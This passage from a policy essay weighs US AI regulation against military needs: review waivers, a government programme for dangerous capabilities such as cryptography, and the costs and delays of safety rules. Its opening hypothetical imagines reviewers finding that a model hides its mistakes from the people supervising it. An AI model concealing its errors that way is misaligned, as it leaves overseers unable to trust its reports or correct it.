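The waiver also means the military learns of faults later than it should. Suppose that on day 60 the reviewers discover that the model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. The developer takes 45 days to fix this, and the reviewers then need the 30 days left in their review, so the public gets a corrected model on day 135. With the waiver, the military has already used the faulty model for 30 days by day 60, and it must either stop or keep using it for another 75 days. Under the contract terms in Memorandum 11, the developer could not withdraw the military's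 copy on its own.

The waiver would also give companies a reason to seek military work and to describe ordinary products as defence products. A company with a military contract could start earning money from the model on day 30, while a competitor with only civilian customers would have to wait until day 90. Reactor companies have similarly used the Energy Department's authority to test designs without a civilian licence. The advantage would be limited as long as civilian sales still needed the full review, but it would grow if reviewers began to treat military use as evidence that a model was safe.

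The Pentagon's incentives are harder to predict. If it couldn't get a waiver, it would have a strong interest in a fast review, and it might help pay for more reviewers or press Congress to weaken the rules. With a waiver, it would have less reason to oppose strict civilian rules but also less reason to care whether the review worked well. The Cold War exemption is supposed to have made this bargain possible. For AI, the bargain covers only the time between the end of training and public release, because a waiver can't give the military a model the developer hasn't been allowed to train.

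The law could reduce these problems by limiting the waiver to a stated task and making it expire when the review ends. It could also require the signing official to notify the regulator, and the civilian review to continue on the same model, so that the regulator could warn the military as soon as it found a fault. An official could still renew such waivers until they became routine, so Congress would also need to know how many the government had issued, even if the details stayed secret.

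### Moving sensitive work into a government programme

Congress could try to recreate the nuclear arrangement by moving some AI work into the government. Officials would list capabilities they considered too dangerous for commercial products, such as breaking widely used encryption or designing a more infectious virus. Developers would have to test their models for these capabilities and block them. A secure government laboratory would do any work the country needed in those areas, and the civilian regulator would have no power over the laboratory.

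Existing proposals do only part of this. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that could match people at every mental task. It wanted the government to give long-term contracts to private AI and cloud companies, which would pay for faster development but leave it with the companies that serve civilians.

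Another proposal would put the government in charge of testing. CIO Dive describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would create a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced models and collect information on how likely they are to cause harm. Developers would have to take part. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure buildings and staff with security clearances, but the developers would still train the models.

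Events in December 2026 give a better idea of how a government programme might begin. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications. According to Digg, the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

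In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

If the report is accurate, the government tried to bring a line of civilian research under an intelligence agency's influence without using a statute, a licence or its own laboratory. This is much less than a government-run AI project, but it suggests that officials may prefer to restrict one kind of work at a time, and that they can begin by asking two companies.

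Cryptography suits this approach relatively well. An attack on a code can be written down and locked away, and most civilians need to know which systems to replace but not how the attack works. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after the companies' disclosures. Officials can publish that advice while keeping the methods of attack secret, at least for a while.

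Even here, the separation is incomplete. The companies' safeguards on their general models suggest that finding new attacks doesn't require a special cryptography model. Developers can keep a document in a government safe, but the skill that produced it remains in the weights of a general model that also helps engineers and students with mathematics. A government laboratory could take over the work and still depend on companies to train the model. Training its own would mean paying for a second frontier model and keeping it up to date.

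The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser raises another objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose their findings carefully, but she opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a Chinese laboratory finds the same weakness a few months later, American secrecy will have left banks and hospitals less prepared. The objection is weaker for plutonium, because learning that a rival has made some does not give anyone else a supply.

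The NSA would also have a conflict of interest, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It can read foreign messages by using a weakness that other people don't know about, so it may keep the weakness secret for longer than bank customers would like.

A government programme is therefore most useful for narrow work that has dangerous results and that few civilians need. It would be a poor way to handle all of frontier AI. The record of Hanford and Fernald is also a reason to give any such programme an outside safety inspector from the start.

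### Rules cheap enough to apply to everyone

The remaining approach is to exempt no one and write rules that don't slow anyone down. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate the cost of such rules by looking at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government.

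METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations, already do similar tests on public models. Alexander puts their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He raises the total to $25 million because a large company would pay higher salaries, and he expects OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 at the time of writing, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train:

$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1 per cent

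$25 million ÷ $75 billion = 0.033 per cent

People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that the true cost would be about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the cost of training, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He allows another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and location tracking for chips. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, a 2 per cent increase in the cost of training would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

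Testing that costs $25 million would be 0.5 per cent of the cost of a $5 billion training run, but 5 per cent of a $500 million one. A fixed cost is thus harder on small developers. The state laws allow for this by putting their heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Alexander's argument about cost is strong. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, a company spending tens of billions of dollars can afford the tests. Their cost is also small compared with other things that affect the race, such as chip smuggling. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

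The main reply is that time matters more than money in a race. A developer with $50 billion can hire more testers, but it can't make up a three-month delay. Alexander's estimate covers rules that let a company release its model as soon as it has done its tests and published its documents. Under MONITOR, the company would have to wait for permission. Under SAFE, the government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing it.

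A rule that continuously slows progress sets a developer back much further over time than one that causes a fixed delay. If a developer can train its next model while officials review the last one, a 90-day review puts every release three months behind schedule, but the delay does not grow. With a limit on capability growth, the delay grows every year. If the limit makes progress 25 per cent slower, the developer loses three months in the first year and another three in the second.

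| Rule | Time lost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day review of each release | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Progress 10 per cent slower | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Progress 25 per cent slower | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Dan Wang estimated the American lead at six to nine months. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a 25 per cent slowdown would use up all of it within two to three years. These figures make the reply to Alexander look strong, but they leave out distillation, which would make Chinese progress depend partly on American releases.

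The review could also delay development by more than three months if it covered internal use. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Under SAFE, evaluators would test a model before the company itself could use it. A long test at that stage would delay the next model as well as the current one, and these delays could add up over several generations.

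Astral Codex Ten accepts that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may one day be under consideration, and by December 2026 some were. The estimate of 1 or 2 per cent is still a fair answer to people who say that SB 53 will make America lose the AI race, but not to people who say the same of a limit on capability growth. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three federal proposals and consider the power to set such limits its most important part. They also note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

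Another serious objection, from the other side, is that a rule may impose little burden because it does very little. Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make the company disclose more. Requiring an army's supplier to publish such a document would not harm the army, but it would also do little for the public.

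Some rules could be useful without delaying a model's release. Security rules are the best example, because the measures that protect a model's weights from criminals also protect them from Chinese spies. In Memorandum 11, Trump already told agencies to help companies protect their models, so a compulsory standard would support something the military wants. It might also increase the American lead in AI. Incident reports also don't delay a release, and the Banks–Gillibrand bill suggests that some senators want the Pentagon to receive more of them.

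Liability is another possibility. SAFE would make developers pay when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. A company would not have to wait for anyone's permission, but it might test for longer if it could lose billions of dollars. The cost would fall mainly on developers whose models caused harm. Congress would still have to decide who paid when a military copy caused the damage, especially if the developer could no longer see or change it.

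There is also some agreement on the basic requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write, follow and publish safety frameworks. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The same administration ordered the military to adopt new models within 30 days, so it seems to believe that outside audits are compatible with the race.

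Rules on training are the hardest to combine with a military exemption. Suppose a law limited how fast developers could increase the capabilities of their models but exempted work for the military. A developer could train a more capable model under the exemption and give the Pentagon a copy. The model would already pose the risks of theft and loss of control that the limit was meant to prevent, and the company would only need permission to sell it to everyone else. To be effective, a limit on training would have to cover the military's suppliers too.
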